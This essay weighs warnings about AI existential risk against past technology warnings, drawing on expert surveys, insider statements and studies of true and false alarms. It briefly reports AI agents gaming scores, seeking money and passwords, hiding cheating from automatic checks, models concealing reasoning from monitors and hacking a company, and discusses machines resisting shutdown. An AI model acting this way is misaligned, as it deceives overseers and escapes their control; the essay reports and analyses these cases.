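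Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois, argued in the same year that almost any goal would give an advanced system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. His example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off because it can't win games while off.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put these arguments in a form that professors and executives read. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the first machine to far exceed human intelligence might become powerful enough to decide the future by itself, and that its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare.

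Turing and Wiener had each written a few paragraphs about the danger. Later writers asked why a machine would want power, how quickly it could improve and whether anyone could switch it off. Callendar had similarly revived a theory of global warming that most experts had dropped.

Most AI researchers ignored warnings about AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people still considered the subject science fiction. They surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, from fewer than a third of those invited. On average, respondents put the chance that human-level AI would end in an existential catastrophe at 18%. But two of the groups came from conferences on general AI and the philosophy of AI, which attract people who already take the subject seriously. Respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors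 put the chance at 8%. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### The insiders return

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, disagreed with Ng. In 2014 he published a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who had unintentionally started the strangelet scare. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Russell argues, much as Wiener did, that a machine that pursues a fixed objective will do harm if its makers leave out something people care about. He says they should instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

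The founders of the leading AI companies had also read the outsiders. Sam Altman praised Bostrom's book in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped found OpenAI that December. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later headed its rival xAI, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both men, along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

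In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google to speak freely. He said that machines might become more intelligent than people and take control sooner than he had expected. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, explained that spring how a "rogue AI" with harmful goals might arise by accident or be built on purpose. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did Altman and Amodei. The one-sentence statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

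Even the most eminent insiders disagree about the risk from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them in warning about it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The table sorts the warners by the four senses of "outsider".

| Year | Who | Discipline | Institution | Credentials | Stake in AI |
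|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing | Inside | Inside | Inside | Reputation |
| 1960 | Wiener | Next to it | Outside | Inside | Little |
| 1965 | Good | Next to it | Outside | Inside | Little |
| 1993 | Vinge | Next to it | Outside | Inside | Little |
| 2000s | Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Outside | Outside | None |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Inside | Outside | Inside | Some |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Outside | Outside | Inside, as a philosopher | None |
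| 2014 | Russell | Inside | Outside | Inside | Reputation |
| From 2015 | Heads of AI companies | Mixed | Inside | Mixed | Very large |
| 2023 | Hinton | Inside | Had just left Google | Inside | Reputation |
| 2023 | Bengio | Inside | Outside | Inside | Reputation |
| 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Inside | Had just left Anthropic | Inside, but junior | Shares in OpenAI |

Only Yudkowsky is an outsider in every column. But he and Bostrom both built careers on warning about AI, so they had a stake in the danger being real, as Peter de Jager eventually did with the year 2000 problem.

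### What most AI researchers think

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. Respondents might want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many expect machines to escape human control.

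The best-known figure for that belief comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

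Grace's team had also found a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022 when it asked about the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. So, unlike Hinton and Bengio, the typical AI researcher had not become much more alarmed by late 2023. But a 5% chance of extinction is still far higher than anyone would accept from a particle collider.

Some researchers distrust the survey's question about extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen, what the hypothetical AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider the danger a real concern. Both have a point, since a vague question can measure how worried people are without producing a reliable probability.

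People who volunteer for such surveys can also differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk* asked nearly the same question of the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey, of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, that found less alarm. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. Extinction was not the main worry that researchers described in their own words. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team member who read thousands of the answers describes the concerns as more varied and immediate, and more about society.

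The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation first when asked what worries them, because misinformation is already happening. However, the 2024 survey predates the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and have driven much of the progress since.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect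 itself. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to look it up.

No large survey has replaced the 2023 one as a source of probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses that survey to represent AI researchers. It asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%. That isn't independent evidence, since the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

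### The laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement describes a real risk that AI will improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down. It doesn't mention extinction or ask any company to slow down now.

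Coxon gave a blunter warning when he resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, where he had worked on the first stage of training new models. In a post on X announcing his resignation, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

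The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the researcher's argument was narrower than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would.

Part of Coxon's claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, and other people could confirm or deny that part. Several confirmed it within weeks.

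- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI do what people want), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, without giving a date.
- Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%, also without a date.
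- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Klainerman (2026) reports Irving's and Williams's figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, gave no number but said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

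Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they refer to different periods and conditions. Hinton has put his estimate at 10 to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The figures do show that these people think the danger is far from negligible. They also worry more than most AI researchers. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, while the median researcher in 2023 gave 5% for the whole future. Some of the gap may come from what people inside the companies have seen, and some from who chooses to work on AI safety.

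In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that both companies had struggled to control the models in internal tests. Some thought training of new models should stop altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

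Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is happening, but not what share of the staff is on each side. They also spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check their accounts.

Industries very rarely give this kind of warning. The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs disputed the evidence against their products for years, and Exxon's chief executive dismissed climate models that matched his own scientists' forecasts. Berg's group is the closest parallel among the earlier cases, but its members stopped the experiments they feared, while the AI companies have carried on.

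### Testimony or promotion?

The insiders' warnings could be testimony against their own interest. Courts tend to trust a statement more when it could harm the person who makes it, and saying publicly that your product might kill everyone seems to be that kind of statement. The warnings could instead help the companies, either by advertising how powerful their products are or by encouraging rules that would hurt smaller rivals more.

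The science writer Philip Ball makes the second case in an October essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which says the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. A month earlier, his *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) suggested that alarm can help sell AI, because a technology able to wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Ball also cites Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, who thinks such claims can distract from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Marcus argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone raises the alarm.

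Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and Marcus thinks that at least some of the companies believe what they say. Both critics object mainly to the competence of the people who give the warnings and to the effect of the warnings, which can attract investors even when they are sincere.

The dates suggest that the idea of AI danger did not begin as promotion. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to advertise, and Altman gave his warning ten months before OpenAI existed. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book and Hawking's prophecies. The industry could therefore have spread the story, but it could not have invented it. But the founders did use the danger as a reason to start their companies, arguing that careful people should build the technology first. That argument gave them a motive to keep believing in the danger.

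Coxon's finances are better evidence of sincerity than anything an executive has said. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six, so he gave up what could have been a lot of money. A marketing campaign would probably not have required that. He still has shares in OpenAI, but they are hard to interpret as evidence. Strict regulation would probably lower their value, but public alarm would raise it if Marcus is right about investors.

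Anthropic's warning to investors is much weaker evidence. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, said in September that the company planned to mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public. Companies list every serious risk in share-offering documents because shareholders can sue over an omission. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the warning whether or not its executives believed it, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

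Marcus's claim about investors is plausible, but he offers little evidence that alarm attracts them. Reuters gives a simpler explanation, that AI has improved sharply since late 2025 and investors have rewarded the progress. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare investment after prominent warnings with investment after new models came out.

Whether regulation would help the leading companies depends on the kind of rule. Expensive licences would favour firms that can afford them. A limit on the most advanced models would bind the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to impose roughly this kind of limit, which would be a strange request from a company trying to protect its lead, unless its executives expected the government to refuse. The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules. Its Treasury secretary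 responded to the idea of a pause by saying that the United States could not stop because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Sincerity also doesn't make the insiders right. Berg's colleagues feared their own experiments and later decided that they had exaggerated the danger. Marcus says that engineers who understand AI may know little about war or about how a machine could kill everyone, and that nobody who predicts extinction has explained that step well. Ball makes a related point about Coxon. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he cited a recent case in which OpenAI's models had hacked another company. Newspapers had already reported that case, so on this question he was giving an opinion rather than inside information. Mills's sources did report things that outsiders could not have known, such as unreleased models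 hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

The companies' actions, which are harder to fake than their executives' statements, have so far been mixed. Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Altman quickly agreed, but both companies launched new models that month. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need their rivals to agree before they can slow down. But OpenAI paused part of its development of advanced models after the hacking and said it was holding back a more powerful one, and Anthropic delayed training a recent model to improve its security. The companies gave something up by delaying, but a company can hold back a model from the public while still using it for its own research. A company that stopped training altogether while its competitors carried on would give much stronger evidence that its leaders believe their own warnings.

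## Which features separated true warnings from false alarms

Sincere people can give false warnings, so anyone judging a new one needs clues other than sincerity. In a 2004 book, the sociologist Allan Mazur looked for such clues in 31 health warnings that had alarmed Americans between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 valid and 13 not, according to Resources, and asked whether the valid ones had looked any different at the start.

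### What Mazur found

Mazur took his cases from Edward Lawless, whose research team had collected more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology frightened part of the public. Lawless chose 45 of them for detailed study, aiming for a representative set but following no strict rules. He left out transport accidents, factory fires and most dangers that only workers faced. Mazur used 31 of the 45, including cases about fluoride in drinking water, birth control pills and nuclear tests.

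For each warning, Mazur recorded who first brought it to the press, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. The source mattered most. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen groups.

A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of health scares. One scare probably leads reporters and officials to look for similar dangers and to accept weaker evidence than usual.

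Warnings that campaigners or journalists had promoted heavily were true about as often as the rest. An episode in Mazur's later book, *Technical Controversies over Public Policy*, may explain why. James Hansen had testified to Congress about global warming three times with little notice before the summer of 1988, when a heat wave and a drought drew a crowd of reporters to his hearing. Coverage then fell in the early 1990s, as the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union dominated the news. These events affected the coverage but had no bearing on whether Hansen was right.

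The totals in the table below are Mazur's, but the split between sources is invented to show how much his main result could depend on a few verdicts.

| Source of the warning | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Officials and citizen groups | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Total | 18 | 13 | 58% |

With these figures, ordinary research is the source of 72% of the true warnings and 23% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If Mazur misjudged four cases, so that two warnings from research counted as true were really false and two from officials counted as false were really true, the shares become 69% and 47%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

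Four mistakes in 31 cases would not be surprising. Mazur accepted that experts can easily disagree about whether a hazard is real. He also made the judgements himself and already had ideas about what might distinguish true warnings. His grant summary, on the website Grantome, describes judging the cases with hindsight and then searching them for "hallmarks". Someone who expects scientists to be right may unconsciously give their warnings the benefit of the doubt. The result is also somewhat circular, because scientists at recognised institutions produce most of the later evidence used to decide which warnings were true.

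Both of Mazur's hallmarks counted against Rachel Carson, even though she was right about the birds. He classed her as a citizen, and *Silent Spring* came out soon after two other scares, over weedkiller on cranberries and the drug thalidomide. *Resources* compares the hallmarks to a bookmaker's odds, which are a poor guide to any single race.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner started with warnings that critics of regulation call false. They first published the work with Krayer von Krauss in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody had accused a government of regulating a danger that did not exist. Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon's 1998 list of "unfounded health scares" included 28 of them.

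Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, set two conditions for a "regulatory false positive":

- Regulators suspected that an activity was risky and took measures to reduce the risk.
- Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They borrowed the term from climate scientists, who use it for a confidence of 67% or more.

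Only four cases met both conditions. The counts below come from the chapter's list of cases.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury still out | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | The hazard exists, and people or wildlife face it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised the alarm and regulators did nothing | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
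| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False positive | The case met both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently through a process that does not happen in people. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate every American against swine flu. About 40 million people were vaccinated and some developed a rare nerve disease, but the epidemic never came. The other two cases were food irradiation, which American regulators stopped approving for years although it was safe for consumers, and a corn disease that led the Department of Agriculture to have too much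 corn planted in 1971.

The 88 alleged false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming and DDT, all of which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks. So people arguing against regulation had listed some of the best-supported warnings of the century as false alarms, which is a good reason to distrust such lists. But the 88 are a sample of critics' complaints, so they are little help in estimating how often warnings in general are true.

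The definition also keeps the number of false positives low. Hansen and Tickner left out the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although most people would call the claim a false alarm. Strong evidence that something is harmless is also hard to get. They mention that the cancer agency IARC had at the time put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated alarms were baseless, there would be 47 false alarms instead of four, more than half the list. Some of those 43 cases were real dangers, so the true number is lower, but it could easily be several times four.

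In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply to the original paper, the statistician Louis Anthony Cox praised the idea of the study but objected to its "real risk" category. He argued that the researchers had called highly uncertain risks real, for example when no safe dose was known or when a survey had found an association that might not be causal. He also objected that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. By such standards, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

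Cox's objection is sound as it applies to the count. Hansen and Tickner replied in their later chapter that they had published their categories so that others could repeat the work. They conceded that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but were confident that few would be genuine false positives.

In the 1959 cranberry scare, government officials announced that some of the crop contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Resources, reviewing Mazur, calls the alarm false, but Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved. If researchers cannot agree on a verdict after more than forty years, a list of distinguishing features based on such verdicts cannot be very exact.

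### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, wanted a method that officials could use before a disaster. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes experts whom the authorities ignored before Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. They call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies no one believed.

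Clarke and Eddy looked for what these episodes had in common and used the answers to create a "Cassandra coefficient". It rates the warning, the decision-makers who must respond, the person giving the warning and the critics who reject it (The Washington Times, 2017). The user considers 24 factors, such as whether the warner relies on data, and scores each of the four as high, medium, low or absent.

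It is unclear what the scores measure. The Washington Times says they show how likely people are to accept the warning, and Big Think quotes Clarke defining a "Cassandra event" as a failed warning. Several factors, such as an off-putting personality, help explain why officials ignored someone who was right, but officials also ignore off-putting people who are wrong. Because Clarke and Eddy built their list mainly from true warnings, they could not tell which of the 24 factors are less common among cranks.

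Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, tested the coefficient on the warnings about Bernard Madoff, an American financier whose huge investment fraud several experts had suspected. Ten of the 24 factors supported the warnings, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. The blogger rated the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the warner high and the critics low, and concluded that the method would have given fairly low priority to the warnings about Madoff, which were correct.

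The blogger then considered other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, a shortage of internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. Each time the answer was "maybe". On the 2008 crisis, the blogger noted that thousands of competent people are always warning that some company is in trouble, and that the few who prove right look much like the rest. The book briefly discusses the population bomb and the year 2000 problem as failed warnings, but the blogger could not see how its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

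### The eight cases side by side

The next table compares the eight historical warnings, each represented by the person best known for it. A precursor counts only if someone had measured it by the time the warning became public. The adaptation column shows whether the size of the harm depended heavily on people changing their behavior.

| Case | Outsider by | Mechanism stated | Precursor | Opponents' stake | Experts moved | Depends on adaptation | Outcome |
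|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Discipline, institution | Yes | Lead in air, sea and blood | Large | Towards, slowly | Little | Vindicated, later harm averted |
| CFCs | Discipline, institution | Yes | CFCs in the air | Large | Towards, quickly | Little | Vindicated, worst harm averted |
| Global warming | Discipline, institution, credentials | Yes | Carbon dioxide, temperature | None in 1938, large later | Towards, over decades | Little for warming, more for its effects | Vindicated, not averted |
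| DDT | Discipline, institution, partly credentials | Yes | Dead birds, residues | Large | Towards on wildlife | Little | Mixed |
| Population bomb | Discipline, institution | Yes | Less food per person | Small | Away | Heavily | False alarm on mass famine |
| Year 2000 problem | Insiders | Yes | Early date errors | Small | Towards | Heavily | Averted in large systems, collapse a false alarm |
| Colliders | Discipline, institution, credentials | Yes, but hypothetical | None | Large | Away | Not at all | False alarm |
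| Recombinant DNA | Insiders | Yes, with an untested step | None | Large | Away | Little | False alarm for ordinary work |

Each warning needs a single verdict before the true and false ones can be counted. If the DDT warning counts as true because DDT harmed wildlife, and the year 2000 warning counts as true because the basic fault was real, then five warnings were true and three were false.

| Feature | True warnings with it (of 5) | False alarms with it (of 3) | Cases it sorts correctly (of 8) |
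|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider by discipline | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Stated a mechanism | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Opponents had a large stake | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Harm depends little on adaptation | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Measured precursor | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Experts moved towards the warning | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Five out of eight is no achievement, because you would get the same score by believing every warning.

Knowing that a warning came from an outsider therefore barely helps to tell whether it was true. Outsiders gave four of the five true warnings and two of the three false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. That ratio depends on debatable choices. It falls to 0.9 if Alice Hamilton, a public health insider, represents leaded petrol instead of Clair Patterson. It falls to 0.8 if Patterson stays but Paul Berg's group counts as outsiders because few of them had studied infectious disease. Lacking credentials also has a ratio of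 1.2, because Guy Callendar and Carson lacked them among the five true warnings and Walter Wagner did among the three false alarms.

All eight warners could say how the harm would happen, so having a mechanism does not separate the true warnings from the false alarms, though the quality of the mechanism might. Molina and Rowland could cite published measurements for nearly every step, while the collider scenarios needed forms of matter that nobody had ever seen. But Paul Ehrlich's argument was also solid except for the step about harvests. Readers in 1968 could see that this was the weak step, but they could not know that it would fail.

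Opponents' financial interests are a reason to distrust their denials, but they don't show that a warning is true. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, another chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, found that in virtually every case they reviewed, companies expected to profit by carrying on. But companies expect to profit from harmless products too, and if a company would deny the danger either way, its denial isn't evidence of safety. Occasionally the people giving the warning have money at stake, as when French oyster farmers campaigned against a poisonous boat paint, and beekeepers against an insecticide, because both groups were losing money.

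People's ability to adapt does not separate true warnings from false alarms either, but it helps to explain why neither Ehrlich's famines nor the collapse predicted for 2000 happened. People cannot adapt to lead in their blood in the same way. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that societies have managed risks better when the causes were well understood, and worse when the danger depended on how people respond to an invention. This claim concerns how well societies cope with hazards, not which warnings are true.

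The movement of expert opinion separates every true warning from every false alarm, but expert agreement is largely how people decide whether a warning was true, so the test is nearly circular. Opinion also takes time to move, so someone who used this test on global warming in 1951 or leaded petrol in 1972 would have dismissed both warnings. It is more useful to ask why expert opinion moved. In the collider and gene-splicing cases, it moved after experts looked for evidence that could have proved them wrong. Most of the experts who rejected Callendar relied on an argument about absorption that Arrhenius had already answered.

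Measured precursors are the most promising of the six features because they are visible early. For lead, CFCs, carbon dioxide and DDT, the measurements showed a long-lasting substance building up. The fall in food supply that Ehrlich cited was also real, but it reflected a few years of harvests and could reverse.

### The trouble with men called Paul

Paul Ehrlich and Paul Berg raised two of the three false alarms, and none of the true warnings came from anyone named Paul. A rule of ignoring warnings from people named Paul would sort seven of the eight cases correctly, missing only Wagner's false alarm. Measured precursors do equally well.

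Coincidences like this are easy to find. If a yes-or-no feature has nothing to do with the truth, each case is like a coin toss. Eight tosses can fall in 2⁸ = 256 ways. In one of them the feature sorts all eight cases correctly, and in eight of them it sorts seven. Another nine sort seven or eight cases wrongly, but then the researcher can simply reverse the rule. So the chance that a useless feature looks this good is

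(9 + 9) ÷ 256 ≈ 7%

Few people stop at one feature. The chance that at least one of 20 unrelated features sorts seven or more cases, in one direction or the other, is

1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 77%

With only the six features in the table, it is still about 35%. Small changes in the verdicts also matter. Counting the year 2000 problem as mostly a false alarm reduces the number of cases that precursors sort correctly from seven to six.

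More cases would help a great deal. Mazur studied 31 warnings, and sorting about 27 of them correctly would be the same proportion as seven out of eight. The chance that at least one of 20 useless features would do that well is less than one in a thousand.

A rule can be properly tested only on cases that weren't used to make it. The rule about Pauls fails that test, because Paul Crutzen was right that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. There is more reason to expect precursors to work, because if the cause of a harm is already operating, someone with good enough instruments should be able to detect it. Precursors may also partly explain why Mazur's research scientists did so well, since ordinary research usually starts from a measurement.

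But precursors do badly on Hansen and Tickner's four false positives, because all four had one.

| False positive | Sign that somebody had measured |
|---|---|
| Swine flu | 12 sick soldiers at an army base, one of whom died |
| Saccharin | Bladder cancer in rats |
| Food irradiation | Fewer surviving young among animals fed irradiated food |
| Corn disease | Heavy damage to the previous year's harvest |

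The swine flu warning had nearly every feature that would make a careful reader believe it. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, the warning came from the government's own disease experts, and it fitted three theories about when epidemics return. Two small studies, one on six volunteers, suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead.

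These four cases are not a fair test either. Regulators rarely act without a measured precursor, so any false alarm they act on will probably have one. False alarms without a precursor are mostly ignored, so they are missing from the list. A measured precursor probably makes a warning more likely to be true, but by less than the eight cases suggest.

### The warnings nobody collected

The same problem of missing cases affects every study here. Investigators often begin with a disaster and look back for people who saw it coming, which leaves out warnings that no disaster followed. Kroll (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, for example, draws lessons for AI from past accidents whose risks were well known beforehand. This method can teach sound lessons about how organisations ignore a known risk, but it can't show how much attention a new warning deserves.

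Suppose 100 engineering projects each have a worried engineer who writes a memo, and two of the projects end in disaster. Someone who investigates the two disasters will find an ignored memo both times, but the other 98 memos warned of disasters that never came. The two cases therefore don't show that managers should always stop work when they receive such a memo. Since every project had one, the existence of a memo doesn't help distinguish the projects that ended in disaster from those that didn't.

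People who compile lists of past warnings usually have a point to make, which affects what they include. Critics of regulation collected the 88 alleged false positives. The European Environment Agency's editors invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution for the first volume of their collection and reported that no suitable ones emerged, but the editors decided what was suitable. Clarke and Eddy wanted the US government to set up an office to handle unusual warnings, and most of the warnings in their book are ones the government should have heeded.

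Lawless had no such cause to argue, but his team worked from the popular press, so they would have missed warnings that a company quietly acted on and warnings that every editor rejected. A reviewer of Mazur's book in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true". The missing cases include true warnings that led to a quiet fix and false ones that everybody forgot, so it is hard to say whether Mazur's 58% is too high or too low.

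Researchers could run a better study without waiting for new disasters. One team would collect every warning about technology that appeared in a few newspapers and technical journals in, say, 1975, and record its features using only documents from that year. A second team, without seeing those records, would judge how each warning turned out. The researchers would publish their list of features before comparing the features with the outcomes, so that nobody could add one afterwards.

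## How AI risk compares with the past warnings

Nobody has run a study like that, so any comparison of AI risk with past warnings has to rely on the eight cases, despite their faults. The table scores AI risk on the same features and lists the earlier episode it most resembles on each.

| Feature | AI risk in late 2026 | Most similar earlier episode |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider by | Nothing at first, later discipline and credentials, now mostly nothing | Global warming |
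| Mechanism stated | Yes, but the later steps are untested | Recombinant DNA |
| Precursor | For the early steps only | Swine flu in 1976 |
| Opponents' stake | Large, but many of the warners share it | Recombinant DNA |
| Experts moved | Some eminent ones towards, the typical researcher hardly at all by 2023 | Global warming in the 1960s |
| Depends on adaptation | Heavily, and the hazard might adapt too | Insects resistant to DDT |
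| Outcome | Unresolved | Mirror life |

Three of these rows are of little use in judging AI risk. Whether a warning came from an outsider barely helped distinguish true warnings from false ones, so it hardly matters that warnings about AI came first from Turing, then from Yudkowsky, an outsider, and later from insiders again. Warnings about global warming came in a similar order, from Arrhenius, then Callendar, then government panels.

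It is also hard to tell how financial interests shape people's views on AI risk. Nick Clegg was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI, when he dismissed much of the talk about AI's future dangers as speculation. But the heads of rival companies, who have just as much money in AI, warn of these dangers themselves. Melanie Mitchell, who calls the extinction claim very unlikely, is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute.

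Expert opinion has not moved far enough in either direction to use as a test, since mainly a few eminent researchers have changed their minds.

Lead and CFCs did not respond to attempts to control them, and insects took years to evolve resistance to pesticides. A capable AI system could respond within a single task, which makes it harder to assume that people will adapt in time, as they did to the threat of famine.

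### The argument, step by step

All eight historical warners could describe a mechanism, so the question is how good the mechanism for AI risk is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the usual argument that AI could escape control. The table breaks that argument into five steps and adds the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
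|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they want a machine to do | Strong. Agents have chased a high score instead of doing what a test was for |
| Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and gather resources | Mixed. Agents have looked for money and passwords, but some ended their own runs to help others |
| A machine that improves itself could quickly far surpass people | Partial. AI is getting better at AI research, but no runaway improvement has followed |
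| The machine would resist being corrected or switched off | Mixed. Agents have hidden cheating from automatic checks, but seldom from people |
| People could not regain control from a superintelligent machine | None, because no such machine exists |

The usual illustration of the opening step is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Mitchell rejects this step for very advanced systems because she does not believe that a superintelligent machine would fail to care about human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. Defenders of the argument reply that a machine could understand those values without acting on them. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, since the disagreement is about machines far more capable than any that exist.

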